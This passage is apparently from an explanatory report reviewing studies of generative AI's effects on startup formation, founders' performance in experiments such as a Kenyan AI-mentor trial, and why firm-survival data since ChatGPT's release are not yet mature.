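Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on newer companies, but not on how long they survived. After ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms that had invested more in exposed markets made 7 to 8 percent more first investments than other investors, and these initial investments were about 12 percent smaller. The total they invested did not clearly change.

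The number of new start-ups rose by about 6 percent in markets with above-median exposure, relative to other markets. The average new start-up there was about 7 percent smaller, and total start-up employment hardly changed. In February 2026, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reported a 7 percent increase in the total number of active start-ups, but the April version of the paper puts that increase at about 1 percent.

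Kim and Kang found that products launched by solo founders had lower engagement afterwards, which they interpret as short-lived entry with little commitment. AI attracting weaker founders could explain this pattern, but so could people launching products as tests and then dropping them, perhaps after only a few weekends of work.

### Does AI help a new firm perform better?

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included fast-food shops and poultry farms. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A random half could ask an AI mentor for advice through WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. The mentor ran on GPT-4 and cost a few dollars per person, compared with hundreds for most business training.

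The mentor made no detectable difference on average. In surveys over the next two months, average monthly profit was about $160 in both groups. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the experiment, those with the mentor did nearly 10 percent worse than those with the guide. Among the other owners, those with the mentor did about 15 percent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

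In their first draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference in results to which suggestions the owners acted on. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, some of it good and some bad. The online appendix gives cutting prices as an example of generic advice that could do harm, and renting out new gaming accessories as a more specific idea that could help.

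This is worrying if cheaper entry mainly attracts weaker founders. If AI advice lowered a weak owner's results by 10 percent and raised a strong owner's by 15 percent, a group split evenly between them would gain 2.5 percent on average, but a group that was three-quarters weak would lose almost 4 percent. New firms as a whole could then do worse with AI, even though it helped the best of them. However, two months is a short time, and even the weaker Kenyan owners already ran a business. More than a third of the owners also used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment, so it did not compare AI use with no AI use.

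The gains were also uneven in *Mapping AI into Production*, the experiment in which all 515 start-ups had AI but only some studied how other companies had reorganised around it. Those that studied other companies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one start-up in this group, a field-services company that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff as a series of AI modules.

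Their average revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group, but the gains were largest among the top tenth of companies. An average can nearly double even if most firms' revenue doesn't change. Suppose 90 start-ups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $20,000 each. If the ten increase their revenue to about $46,000 and the others stay the same, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. A venture capitalist who owns shares in all 100 would benefit from this increase even though the typical founder's revenue hadn't changed.

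The 39.5 percent drop in demand for outside investment refers to how much founders said they wanted to raise. Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, puts the difference at about $220,000, which implies a target of roughly $560,000 in the comparison group and $340,000 in the other. Some founders may have lowered their targets simply because the case studies persuaded them they should need less, a belief they had not yet tested. The programme lasted ten weeks, too short to show which companies would survive.

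### Which firms are old enough to judge

The oldest firms founded since OpenAI released ChatGPT turned four on November 30, 2026, so nobody can calculate a five-year survival rate for this group until late 2027. The table shows when every firm founded in a given year will be old enough for that calculation.

| Year founded | All could have survived three years by | All could have survived five years by |
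|---|---|---|
| 2021 | End of 2024 | End of 2026 |
| 2022 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| 2023 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| 2024 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| 2025 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |

As of early December 2026, only firms founded by early December 2023 can have a three-year record. The wait is longer for American employers, because some founders take months to hire anyone. A founder who applied for a tax number in December 2023 and hired her first employee in October 2024 will reach three years as an employer in October 2027, and official records will take time to reflect that.

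Firms founded in 2023 are also a poor guide to later ones. They started when AI models were much weaker and more expensive, and when interest rates were high. If they survive less often than firms founded in 2021, expensive borrowing could be the reason. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing industries that are more and less exposed to AI, as the studies of entry do.

Data on first-year closures are available sooner, but low-cost tests of business ideas distort them most. The early Chicago project page reported no change in closures, but its data ended when the oldest firm founded since ChatGPT's release was only ten months old.

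Closure records can also make successful firms look like failures. If a larger company buys a start-up and absorbs its staff, the start-up may disappear from the records just as a bankrupt one does, even if its founders made a large profit on the sale. Employer records leave out one-person businesses altogether, so they can't be used to tell whether those businesses survive.
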